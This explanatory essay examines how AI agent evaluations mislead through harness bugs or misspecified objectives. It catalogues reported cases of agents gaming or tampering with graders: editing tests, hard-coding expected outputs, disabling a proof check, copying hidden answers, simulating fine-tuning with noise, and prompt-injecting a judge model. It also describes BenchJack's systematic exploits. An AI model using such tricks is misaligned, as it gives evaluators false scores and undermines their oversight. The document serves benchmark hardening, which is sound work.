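# Environment bugs and misspecified objectives in evaluations of AI agents

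## What is an agent evaluation, and in what two ways can its score mislead?

An agent evaluation tests how well an AI agent carries out a task. The agent is a language model that works over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser to read files, run programs and respond to the results. At the end, software checks the work and reports a score. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains that developers and independent evaluators use such scores to track what models can do and to inform decisions about real-world use. These uses assume that a passing score means the agent did the task. Sometimes it doesn't, either because the testing software is broken or because the software runs correctly but checks the wrong thing.

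### From instruction to score

In a small invented coding task, a public library's program miscalculates the late fee whenever a loan runs past the end of the year. The agent's instructions are to find and fix the fault so that the program charges the right amount for every loan.

Before the agent starts, the harness prepares the ground. The harness is the software that sets up the test, runs the agent, collects its work and reports a score. Here it lays out a fresh copy of the library's program and opens a command line. Together these make up the environment, which is everything the agent can observe or change during the test, including files, services and any simulated world. Around the environment stands the sandbox, a barrier meant to keep the agent's actions inside. (The AI company Anthropic, in a guide for engineers, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, also speaks of an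 "agent harness", the layer that connects the model to its tools. A score always belongs to the model and that layer together.)

The agent then opens the file that computes fees, runs the program on a loan from late December to early January, gets an absurd fee, edits a line and runs the program again. The record of every command and reply is called the transcript. When the agent stops, the harness passes the edited program to the verifier, the part of the harness that decides whether the agent did the task. For code, the verifier usually consists of unit tests, which are short programs that each feed in a known case and compare the answer with the correct one. For other tasks, it may be a script or a second language model with a marking scheme. The agent's claims about its own work should count for little. In an example from Anthropic, a booking agent announces a successful booking, but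 the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

If all the tests pass, the harness records a success. Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators usually repeat a task, and the score can depend heavily on how they summarize the repeats. An agent that passes 75% of its runs has about a 98% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, but a 42% chance of passing all three.

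*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for monitoring evaluation runs, describes a run as a fixed sequence: setup, the agent's phase, handoff of the work, computation of the outcome, collection of the reward, and release of the results. It stresses that the score depends on the whole sequence. An agent can change a file early on that the verifier reads only at the end, and even a correct scoring formula will then produce a misleading score.

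The same setup can be used to measure what a model can do (a capability evaluation) or what it tends to do (a propensity evaluation). *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in almost the same words, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links propensity to the conditions under which the agent will actually work. The library task, as described so far, is a capability evaluation.

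The data-entry test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) is a propensity evaluation built from similar parts. The agent gets a command line and a set of small tasks, each described in its own file, and must save an answer to every task. One of the files is empty. The prompt explains that the grading code only loosely checks that every task has an answer in the right format. If the agent invents an answer that passes, and doesn't mention in it that the description is missing, the researchers count the run as gamed. They deliberately made this require little skill so that they could measure how often both weak and strong models do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluations have mostly measured capabilities because propensities lack a formal model comparable to the one that relates ability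 to difficulty.

### A walker and a boat

Misleading scores are older than language-model agents. Many classic cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and from digital evolution, in which software breeds candidate designs and keeps those with the highest "fitness".

In 2019 the YouTube programmer Code Bullet tried to teach a simulated figure to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list that Victoria Krakovna began in 2018, attributes this to a quirk in Box2D, the simulation's physics engine. One leg could clip into the other, and the overlap produced phantom forces that moved the figure along.

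*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes a similar case in more detail. A team was evolving soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells. The time steps were then so coarse that the lowest cells could sink into the floor between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upward, which added energy with no physical source, and the robots used it to vibrate quickly across the ground.

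The free energy in this world was an implementation bug, a fault in which the environment, sandbox or harness does not do what its designers meant it to do.

A score can also mislead when it rewards something other than the intended goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an example from CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing fast, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that points would reflect racing well enough and added the game to an internal benchmark for learning systems. The agent it trained found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing each pass to hit them as they returned. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way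 on the track, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

In OpenAI's account, the game worked correctly and awarded points by its own rules, but points were a poor measure of racing. This is objective misspecification, in which the software implements a goal or success criterion as intended, but that goal or criterion does not capture what the designers wanted.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three specifications. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, the "design specification" is the proxy the designer builds into the system, and the "revealed specification" is how the system behaves. Objective misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, while an implementation bug is a gap between the design specification and the software meant to carry it out. People easily confuse the two, partly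 because both show up in the system's behavior.

### The library task in two versions

Now suppose that two teams build an evaluation out of the library task. Call the results the unlocked version and the thin version.

The unlocked version has excellent tests, covering forty loans of every length, including leap years and year ends. The team meant to block the agent's access to the test files, but a setup mistake leaves them editable. An agent fails to find the fault in the fee calculation and instead changes the tests so that the unfixed program passes. The harness runs the changed tests and reports a success.

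In the thin version, the agent can't reach the test files, but there are only three, and they use the instruction's three example loans. The agent hard-codes the correct fee for each of those loans and leaves the calculation broken. Again, every test passes and the harness reports success.

Neither library can charge its readers correctly, so both runs are false passes, runs that the verifier scores as successes though the agent did not do the task. The reverse error is a false fail, as when the agent repairs the program properly but a test expects "1.50" and the program prints "1.5". Both false passes get the same score as an honest repair would in either version, so the score can't be used to tell the three apart. It therefore helps to separate exposure, which means that a task contains an exploitable flaw, from use, which means that a particular run exploited it. Both versions of the library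 task expose a flaw to every agent that attempts them, including those that simply fix the fees.

The scores in the two versions mislead for different reasons. In the unlocked version, the tests that produced the score were no longer the ones the designers wrote. If someone restores the original tests and runs them on the same submission, it fails, and nobody has to rethink what a correct late fee is. In the thin version, the designers' own tests ran unchanged on the work the agent submitted, and that work would pass them again on a perfectly secured machine. Fixing the thin version therefore requires someone to work out what "the right amount for every loan" means and write tests for it.

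Zheng and colleagues distinguish the structural integrity of a run from "semantic adequacy". Structural integrity is roughly whether influence and information crossed only the permitted boundaries. Semantic adequacy is whether the evidence the verifier accepts shows what the benchmark is meant to measure. They introduce the problem with two real runs that both earned full reward, but from different causes.

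Automated program repair produced both patterns years before language models were used for it. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves patches for faulty programs and favors the candidates that pass the most tests. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list every time. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files stored on disk. One candidate deleted the target files, and because the scoring code had nothing left to compare, it gave perfect scores to that candidate and others.

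GenProg's empty list resembles the case where a test checks too little, and its deleted files come close to the case where the agent can tamper with the test. Lehman and colleagues had two categories that seem to fit this distinction: "misspecified fitness functions", and "unintended debugging" for cases in which evolution exploits unknown bugs. But they put both GenProg stories under misspecified fitness functions.

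### "Reward hacking" and "specification gaming"

That classification is typical. Researchers have two common names for high scores achieved without the intended result, and each name now covers both faults.

The term "reward hacking" covered both software bugs and badly chosen goals from early on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for cases in which an easy solution formally maximizes the objective function but perverts the designer's intent. The paper presented this as a generalization of wireheading, in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that delivers its reward. Its first example is a software bug, a buffer overflow in the reward function. The next is a badly chosen goal: a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. The paper noted that solutions can game objective functions "or their implementation", and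 used the same term for both.

"Specification gaming" has been used for both the boat and the sliding walker, although it sounds as if it should cover only the boat. Krakovna's April 2018 blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, defined it as finding a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. The post treated the hacking of reward functions as one instance and called the category "somewhat vague". The list that grew out of the post included both the boat and the walker, along with many other simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues later justified this by defining "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment as well as the reward, so that a physics bug counts as a mistaken assumption within the specification. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) likewise mentions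 bugs in training environments as an example of "subtle misspecifications".

The terms are also easy to confuse because reinforcement learning responds to whatever reward it gets, and the reward doesn't show whether a bug produced it. Amodei and colleagues point out that, from the agent's perspective, the overflow is part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is a valid strategy like any other. People who collect such cases also tend to start from the agent's behavior, which looks much the same whether the cause is a bug or a misspecified objective.

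*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses "reward hacking" as the umbrella term and divides it into "reward gaming", where the agent exploits a misspecified reward, and "reward tampering", where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. It separates the two because gaming calls for a more accurate reward, while tampering may call for more robust software and hardware around it. This distinction is similar to the one between the thin and unlocked versions of the library task, but not identical, since the walker exploited a bug without touching the computation of its reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 anecdote collection, also has separate sections for systems that game a training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, though it describes its categories as somewhat overlapping.

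Researchers have not settled on terms. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" as near synonyms, but note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploitation during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for the general failure and "reward hacking" to emphasize exploitation of the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism, including test harnesses. Hamin and Edelman define "cheating" as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and its implementation, which also covers both environment bugs and misspecified objectives.

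For agent evaluations, the most useful sense of "reward hacking" is the broad one, which means raising the measured score without doing the intended task, by either route. Strictly speaking, there may be no reward involved, since a finished model need not learn anything from its score on a test. The broad sense also doesn't distinguish between the two routes. If the team that built the library task were told only that an agent "reward hacked" it, they would not know whether to lock up the tests or write more of them.

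## Is exploiting a bug different from exploiting a badly specified goal?

The two faults look clearly different because the two library teams need different repairs. But one could also call them examples of the same mistake, since each team held a false belief about its own test and awarded a success it never meant to.

### The case for a single fault

Krakovna and colleagues defend the single-fault view using the sliding walker. They argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", in this case the programmer's mistaken picture of the physics. This is their reply to readers who might find simulator bugs amusing but irrelevant because the real world has no simulator to break. As a real-world counterpart, they describe a traffic system whose designers might assume, probably without noticing, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. If a clever agent could find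 a hole, the task was misspecified from the start. Such assumptions become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

This claim is hard to dispute as a description of the designers' mistake. People intend more than they write down, and someone designing a walking task is unlikely to think of adding a rule that legs may not pass through each other.

The mathematics gives the view some support, though less than it first seems to. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward function with a proxy that stands in for it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the total reward it can expect. The two reward functions are "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. *Imperfect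 World Models are Exploitable* (2026) holds the reward fixed and varies the world instead. It compares two transition models, which are descriptions of what each action leads to, and calls them exploitable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

where $J_T(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the world $T$. The paper is mainly about agents that plan inside an inaccurate model, but the definition fits a faulty simulator too. For the walker, $T$ is the physics that the programmer imagined, in which walking beats sliding, and $T'$ is the simulator as it actually ran, in which sliding won.

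The paper proves that one can redescribe every such case as reward hacking, because given the two policies, there is always a second reward function that ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$ in the world $T$. This function rewards whatever $\pi'$ does more often than $\pi$. It contains nothing about legs, collisions or the error in the simulator, so a programmer who had only that function wouldn't know what to repair. Some cases of reward hacking, however, can't be redescribed as simulator errors. Suppose the true reward is for pressing one button and the proxy reward is for pressing another. No mistake about where the buttons lead can produce the same reversal, because neither reward depends on where they lead.

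The two kinds of error also grow differently as a task gets longer. Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the model's probabilities are off by at most a small amount $\delta$. The paper's approximate bound then allows reversals of about $100\delta$ over an effective horizon of 10 steps, and $10{,}000\delta$ over 100 steps, because errors about where the agent ends up compound. Reward errors of $\delta$ per step only add up, giving $10\delta$ and $100\delta$ over the same horizons. These are worst cases for small, fully observed worlds, which a command-line environment is not, but they suggest that the two faults differ in substance.

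### The case for a line

The practical argument for distinguishing the two faults is that they need different repairs. Dharna and colleagues also make this argument, and add that repairing an environment can mean enforcing unstated constraints as well as fixing bugs. But they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since the reward and the environment's constraints jointly specify the task. Krakovna and colleagues group the faults under one name, but still close by listing separate challenges: capturing the human concept of the task, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing the agent from tampering with its reward.

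Zheng and colleagues turn this into a rule for BenchShield, their monitoring system. They put two failures in the same class only if both break the same condition and require the same evidence and the same repair, however similar the attacks look. People can apply this rule without agreeing on how much the word "specification" covers.

Their model describes who can see or change what at each stage from setup to release. Resources can belong to the agent, such as its working copy of the library's program, belong to the verifier, such as hidden tests, or be shared. During setup, the harness puts these resources in place and removes anything left from earlier runs. In the agent's phase, the agent may view and change what it has permission to use. At the handoff, only the requested work passes to the verifier. Once the harness has collected the score, it releases logs, feedback and results, which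 may influence later runs.

Six structural conditions, I1 to I6, protect these crossings. A seventh, I7, concerns what the result means. The library examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | What must hold | How the library test could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | Protected material stays hidden from the agent | The agent can read the file of expected fees |
| I2, authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the verifier | The agent can edit the tests |
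| I3, handoff | Agent-made material reaches the verifier only as declared work | The verifier also picks up a stray settings file that the agent wrote |
| I4, reward provenance | The score comes from the verifier's trusted output | The harness reads the score from a file in the agent's workspace |
| I5, failure handling | A crash, timeout or unreadable result never counts as a pass | The tests crash and the harness records a success |
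| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers carry nothing improper into later work | An old log with the expected fees survives into the next run |
| I7, semantic adequacy | The accepted evidence means what the benchmark intends | Three loans come out right and the rest don't |

Zheng and colleagues wrote this life cycle in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely enough for a program to explore their reachable states. The program checked that secured configurations never reach a forbidden state, and that unsafe ones produce a concrete trace of the failure. It also checked that it remains possible to succeed honestly, since a test that nobody can pass would otherwise count as secure. These checks validate the model, but whether a real harness matches it depends on the harness's actual permissions, network rules and files.

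I7 is outside those guarantees. The model records it as a question for a reviewer, because knowing who touched which file can't establish whether three loans are enough.

Implementation bugs mostly show up as breaches of I1 to I6, and misspecified objectives as failures of I7, but the fit is loose. For example, Zheng and colleagues translated the findings of BenchJack, an earlier tool for auditing benchmarks, into their own scheme. They assigned weak text matching in a verifier to I7 if it accepts a wrong answer and to I5 if it accepts an answer that the verifier failed to parse, though the same few lines of code could do both. I5 also fits awkwardly in the structural group because no sandbox mechanism in the isolation experiment that accompanies the model removed failures of I5 or I7. Both depend on how the verifier interprets a result.

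The model accounts for this by classifying each link in a run rather than the run as a whole. One exploit may break several conditions in sequence, and a failed attempt isn't part of the chain that produced the score.

### A weakened proof check and a copied answer

Zheng and colleagues motivate the model with two runs on Terminal-Bench 3, a public benchmark of command-line tasks. The verifier ran in isolation in both runs, so the agent couldn't edit it.

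One task asked for a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks mathematical proofs. The agent was to submit changes to the source files, and the verifier would apply them and rebuild the project from scratch. The agent submitted something that wasn't a proof, along with a change that switched off the part of Lean that would have rejected it. The rebuild succeeded and the run earned full reward. (The agent had also tried to alter some saved build files, but it abandoned the attempt and the alteration never entered the submission.)

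This case is mixed. The verifier ran as instructed, and the agent submitted its work through the one permitted channel. But the agent controlled the settings of the proof check, which only the verifier should have controlled (I2). Those settings were part of the submitted work (I3), so a clean rebuild no longer meant that anyone had proved the theorem (I7). This is an implementation bug in the sense that the designers surely meant the check to run and it didn't. It is also a misspecified criterion, since the software correctly applied the rule "the submitted project must build" and the rule was too weak. Both descriptions are true, and which one sounds better depends on how precisely one states the designers' intent. Krakovna and colleagues' argument is strongest in this case.

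The repair is less ambiguous. Most of it is structural, even though the damage was to the meaning of the result. Rejecting submissions that touch that setting would deal with only one symptom. Zheng and colleagues want the designers to decide which agent-made material may influence the check, and to have the harness enforce that decision.

In the other task, the agent had to work out which noisy telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. It found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answer files, and converted the answers into the required format. Its output passed ten tests of structure and accuracy, and this run also earned full reward.

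Here the submitted file was correct. In another accepted run on the same task, an agent built its own matching procedure from the billing records and received the same reward. The two runs differed in how the agents reached their answers, which the submitted files don't record. More tests would have exposed the hard-coded fees in the thin library task, but no comparison with an answer key, however complete, can reveal that a file came from the key.

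Zheng and colleagues write that this run breached no structural boundary, but also that the shortcut entered at I1 because the agent could reach protected answers over the network. The two statements are compatible if "structural" refers to the submission, which had the right name, format and route. The task permitted network access but forbade the published labels, so only someone who judged what the downloaded files were could tell that the agent had obtained forbidden material over an allowed connection. A team could repair the task by keeping the answers out of reach, which is an engineering job, or by requiring evidence of how the agent derived its grouping, which changes what counts as success.

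### Other ways to divide the same failures

Researchers have drawn other distinctions, but not all of them match the one between bugs and badly specified goals.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), requires two kinds of validity for a score to show what it is supposed to. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the verifier reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. A bug or a poor design can cause either to fail.

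The checklist's distinction between outcome validity and task validity sometimes matches the distinction between a badly specified goal and a bug. Zhu and colleagues made two repairs to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One check looked for a certain command in a database log without confirming that the command had run, which inflated measured performance by 32.5%. They describe the repair to this check, which falls under outcome validity, as a change of design. Another attack required agents to make the application contact a server, but agents could contact the server directly. Closing that route lowered success rates by 10%. This repair falls under task validity, and they describe it as a change of implementation.

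The distinction between a bug and a badly specified goal does not hold in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the benchmark counts the agent as successful if it leaves the database as it was. No software malfunctions, yet an agent that does nothing passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues reasonably present this as a failure of task validity, since the agent needs no knowledge of ticketing rules, and later, also reasonably, list it under their outcome checks, since the target state is trivial.

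Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in automated scoring to earn a high score without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Contamination can have different origins. Their center, CAISI, found that agents had discovered one secret string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. On another benchmark, agents looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix, using internet access that the evaluators had deliberately allowed. Grader gaming is also a mixed category, since it includes both writing code to fit the tests and bypassing the tests altogether.

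Exploits can also be divided by whether the agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses this criterion to distinguish reward tampering from reward gaming, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the distinction. The latter paper separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. In its example of input tampering, an agent earns reward by moving diamonds into a goal area, but it can also add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function is intact and correctly counts the diamonds in its input, including the fake ones.

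Everitt and colleagues first say that tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", because a tampered input leads the reward function to give the wrong reward. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its position receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. This case involves a bug, tampering and gaming. Their definition of tampering also depends on intention. An agent that turns its head changes the reward function's input, but this is tampering only when the change goes beyond the range the designers intended.

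The next table classifies the two library runs and the two Terminal-Bench runs under each of the four schemes. Zheng and colleagues classified the Terminal-Bench runs, and the other entries follow from the published definitions.

| Scheme | Edited library tests | Hard-coded fees | Weakened proof check | Copied customer labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | I2 | I7 | I2, I3 and I7 | I1 and I7 |
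| Zhu and colleagues | Outcome validity by definition, task validity by the checklist | Outcome validity | Outcome validity | Task validity |
| Hamin and Edelman | Grader gaming | Grader gaming | Grader gaming | Solution contamination |
| Everitt and colleagues | Tampering | Gaming | Tampering | Gaming |

Zhu and colleagues have two entries because of SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark that left its tests within the agent's reach. They classify this under task validity, as a failure to isolate the agent, although it corrupts the verdict. Grader gaming covers three of the four runs, including both library runs. The distinction between tampering and gaming separates the two library runs, but it groups the copied labels with the hard-coded fees, even though blocking access would help only with the copied labels.

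*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) draws the distinction closest to the contrast between the two library runs. It separates "environmental hacking", in which agents interfere with external validation, from outputs that exploit the verifier's definition of correctness.

### Flaws that designers chose

An implementation bug is a departure from what the designers intended, so the term is hard to apply when they leave an exploit available on purpose. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to the software that evaluates it, so that researchers can watch reward hacking develop during training. The paper acknowledges that production systems wouldn't usually be set up this way, since restricting permissions is easier than the intervention it studies. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants known shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks to see which agents take them. Its judges classed 57.1%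 of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking.

An editable test file is a bug in the unlocked library task, but in these experiments the researchers provide the same kind of access on purpose. The objective isn't misspecified in the usual sense either, because the researchers know that the score is false and are measuring how the model behaves when a false score is available. The agent may act identically in both settings, so its action alone can't show whether there was a fault. Zheng and colleagues' scheme handles this reasonably well because it records that the agent gained control of something and lets designers declare separately that they exposed answers intentionally, and why.

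Choices made for convenience are harder to classify than choices made for research. CAISI had allowed internet access on the coding benchmark so that agents could install the software their tasks required, but the access also served another purpose. The connection worked as configured, and the success criterion wasn't the problem, or at least not the main one. The case therefore doesn't fit a strict division into malfunctions and bad criteria. Zheng and colleagues' rule suggests treating it like an unintended leak, because the evidence is in network records and the repair is to narrow access.

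All of these judgments depend on somebody's intention, and evaluators differ on how to establish it. *Background*, published with the CAISI findings by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the center, makes the evaluator's intent decisive. A run can count as cheating even if the prompt stated no rule and the model had no way to know. According to CyberScoop, the UK AI Security Institute defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut toward a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly disallowed by the rules. Written rules are easier to apply and fairer to the model. For validity, though, the US approach seems right, because violating an unstated assumption can ruin a measurement as thoroughly as breaking a written rule.

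### Training rewards and test scores

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects to the term for a different reason. It separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces behavior that earns high reward but that the developers did not want, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task given to it in words. The boat in the lagoon is misspecified-reward exploitation. For task gaming, the essay cites an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a model. After several failures, o1-preview made the script copy the reference model and add random noise to simulate the effect of fine-tuning.

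Diagnosing misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing the reward function that trained the model. Task gaming is a behavior that one can identify without that knowledge. The two often occur together, because rewarding a model during training for cheating on tests will teach it to cheat on tests. But each can occur without the other. A reward that slightly favors the word "genuinely" can make a model overuse it without gaming any task. Training on documents about reward hacking can induce task gaming, and so can training in which every outcome label is correct.

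The distinction between training and evaluation is separate from the one between bugs and badly specified goals. Either setting can have tests that the model can edit (a bug) or tests that check too little (a badly specified goal). The essay warns that people confuse the two settings. It describes a study that introduced specification gaming with examples of flawed training rewards, then demonstrated it with finished models cheating at chess, without analyzing the models' training. The study made no false claim, but a reader could easily conclude that it had found a flaw in the training reward.

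The difference between exploiting a bug and exploiting a badly specified goal would nearly disappear for a model that pursued reward for its own sake and could work out how training assigns it, because it would treat training itself as a task to game. The essay's author knows of no observed example and advises against defining terms around this possibility.

An evaluator who catches a model cheating can't conclude from that alone that its training reward was flawed. NIST notes that models may have had chances to learn reward-hacking strategies during training, which is a good reason to look for cheating at test time. But if a finished model edits the library's tests, the team knows that the tests need securing. It would need evidence from the model's training to say that a training reward also needs repair.

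## Which faults in test software let an agent score without doing the task?

Several agent benchmarks have had a weakness like the library's editable tests: an agent could influence the process that checked its work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, searched for such weaknesses systematically. They reviewed published cases of reward hacking, sorted the causes into eight classes, and built BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for all eight in a benchmark's code. BenchJack then tries to earn the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

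### Test results that a submission can change

Their main example is SWE-bench, one of the most widely cited tests of coding agents. Each task comes from a real problem reported in an open-source program. The agent receives the report and the program's code, and submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the code. The harness applies the patch and runs the tests inside a container, an isolated software environment that behaves much like a separate machine. The verifier then reads the results that the container prints.

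The harness guards against edited tests by restoring the test files from the original human fix before running them. But a patch can also add new files, which the harness leaves in place. Some of these can change the results that the testing program reports, and the verifier accepts those results. BenchJack used the same short addition to pass all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had screened for unclear problems and unfair tests.

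This is an implementation bug because the designers meant to record whether the tests passed, but the software recorded what the container printed about them. It is awkward to fix because testing a program requires running it, so the submission always has some contact with the testing process. Moving the tests to a fresh container doesn't help if the patch itself contains the alteration.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. The switch did not fix the trust flaw, and BenchJack also passed all 731 tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

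Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report another fault in SWE-bench Pro. The original harness ran the verifier in the same sandbox the agent had used, so changes the agent made outside its patch, for instance to the programs that run the tests, could still affect the grade. A scripted agent could get full marks without editing any source code. Their revised version fixes this by grading each patch in a clean container.

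### The eight classes

Six of the eight classes are faults of isolation or trust. In each, something the agent controls, or something it shouldn't see, crosses a boundary the designers relied on. The other two, weak string matching and gaps in evaluation logic, can be bugs, misspecified objectives or something in between.

An *isolation failure* occurs when the agent and the verifier share an environment or a running process, so that the agent's changes may affect the grading. SkillsBench, which tests how well agents use written packages of know-how, gave the agent full administrator rights in the container where the verifier would later run, so the agent could replace the tools the verifier would use.

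*Trusting untrusted output* means that the verifier or harness accepts a result that the agent could have written. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 coding tasks that each allow about 20 hours of work, reads its final score from a file in a folder that the agent can write to. Even if the scoring formula is correct, the harness cannot distinguish the verifier's score from one the agent wrote.

These two classes overlap a good deal. Wang and colleagues list the SWE-bench Verified flaw under untrusted output in their summary, use it to illustrate isolation failure in an appendix, and also cite a gap in evaluation logic when describing the full exploit. One flaw can match several classes, so the classes seem best read as a checklist.

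The third class is *remote code execution into the evaluator*, in which the verifier runs text from the agent as if it were part of its own program. The agent and verifier don't need to share an environment, because the agent's answer carries the code. AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, includes database questions that should be answered with a list. The processing code didn't enforce that format, and it evaluated certain replies as program code. A reply could then change how answers were compared, for that question and every later one. In the library test, the equivalent would be asking the agent for a late fee and running whatever it entered as code.

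*Answers shipped with the test* are reference solutions that the agent can reach. NetArena, which tests agents on managing computer networks, published all 5,000 question-and-answer pairs for one of its applications alongside its code. MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, kept its answers behind file permissions. But it made its hidden test sets by splitting public competition data in a repeatable way, so anyone with that data could reconstruct them. Restricting access to files can't protect an answer that is already public, although cutting off the internet can keep the agent from fetching it.

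*Excessive permissions* are powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights, write access to the host machine or an unrestricted internet connection. The program that ran AgentBench's database questions could control other containers on its host, though it only had to compare answers. Wang and colleagues rate this class by what it makes possible in combination with other flaws, since it rarely breaks a benchmark by itself. For example, internet access does little damage to a test whose answers aren't online.

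*Prompt injection into a judging model* affects benchmarks in which a second language model grades the answers. WebArena, a test of web navigation, pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing separating it from the grading instructions. The judge could therefore treat an answer phrased as an instruction as part of those instructions. This resembles code execution, but the text influences a model instead of being run as code, and its effect is less certain.

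*Weak string matching* can let an agent score without doing the task even when the boundary holds. WebArena checked 335 of its 812 tasks only by comparing text, and in many cases its verifier accepted any reply that contained the expected answer. If the expected answer is "6" or "yes", a long reply that lists hundreds of numbers along with "yes" and "no" will contain it. After patches had closed the benchmark's more serious flaws, a single fixed reply of this kind still passed 52 tasks, about 6% of the total. As with the library's three thin tests, the criterion is weak, because a reply can contain a 6 without the agent having found out that the answer was 6.

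The last kind of fault is the *evaluation logic gap*, in which the scoring code skips a check or awards success by default. Some of these gaps are bugs. Terminal-Bench required every reported test result to be a pass, so a run that reported no results satisfied the rule. When MLE-bench's scoring code broke down on a malformed submission, it recorded a missing score, which a later step didn't treat as a failure. Other gaps reflect a choice about what to reward. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, includes some impossible tasks that the agent passes by declaring failure. An agent that always gives up immediately gets about 30 passes, as the do-nothing agent does on τ-bench's airline tasks.

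FieldWorkArena is a benchmark of practical field work that was not among the ten in the BenchJack audit. Its validation step checks only that the last message came from the agent and never compares the message with the correct answer, so any reply passes. A programmer may have forgotten to connect the real comparison, which would make this a bug, or someone may have decided that getting a reply was enough for the time being, but the code would be the same either way.

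*Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating verifiers, gives examples that are closer to misspecified objectives. Its audit used "near-misses", solutions altered just enough to be wrong, and counted a flaw as confirmed only if the altered solution got the predicted score when run. One data-processing task asks the agent to assign transactions to customers. The verifier compares five overall totals but doesn't check which customer received which transaction, so it gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to an unknown customer. In DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece removed. An agent can benefit from these gaps without tampering with anything, and an honest but careless agent can do so without noticing.

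### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

BenchJack guides an ordinary coding agent (Claude Code in the published results) through three stages. It first reads the benchmark's code to learn how scoring works and where material from the agent being tested reaches the verifier. It then checks for the eight classes of flaw, recording each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and revises it to cover more tasks. Wang and colleagues included this last stage because a score is easier to check than a list of suspected flaws.

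They also set rules to keep the exploits realistic. The benchmark must run through its official starting point, with nothing changed beforehand, and the exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during the run.

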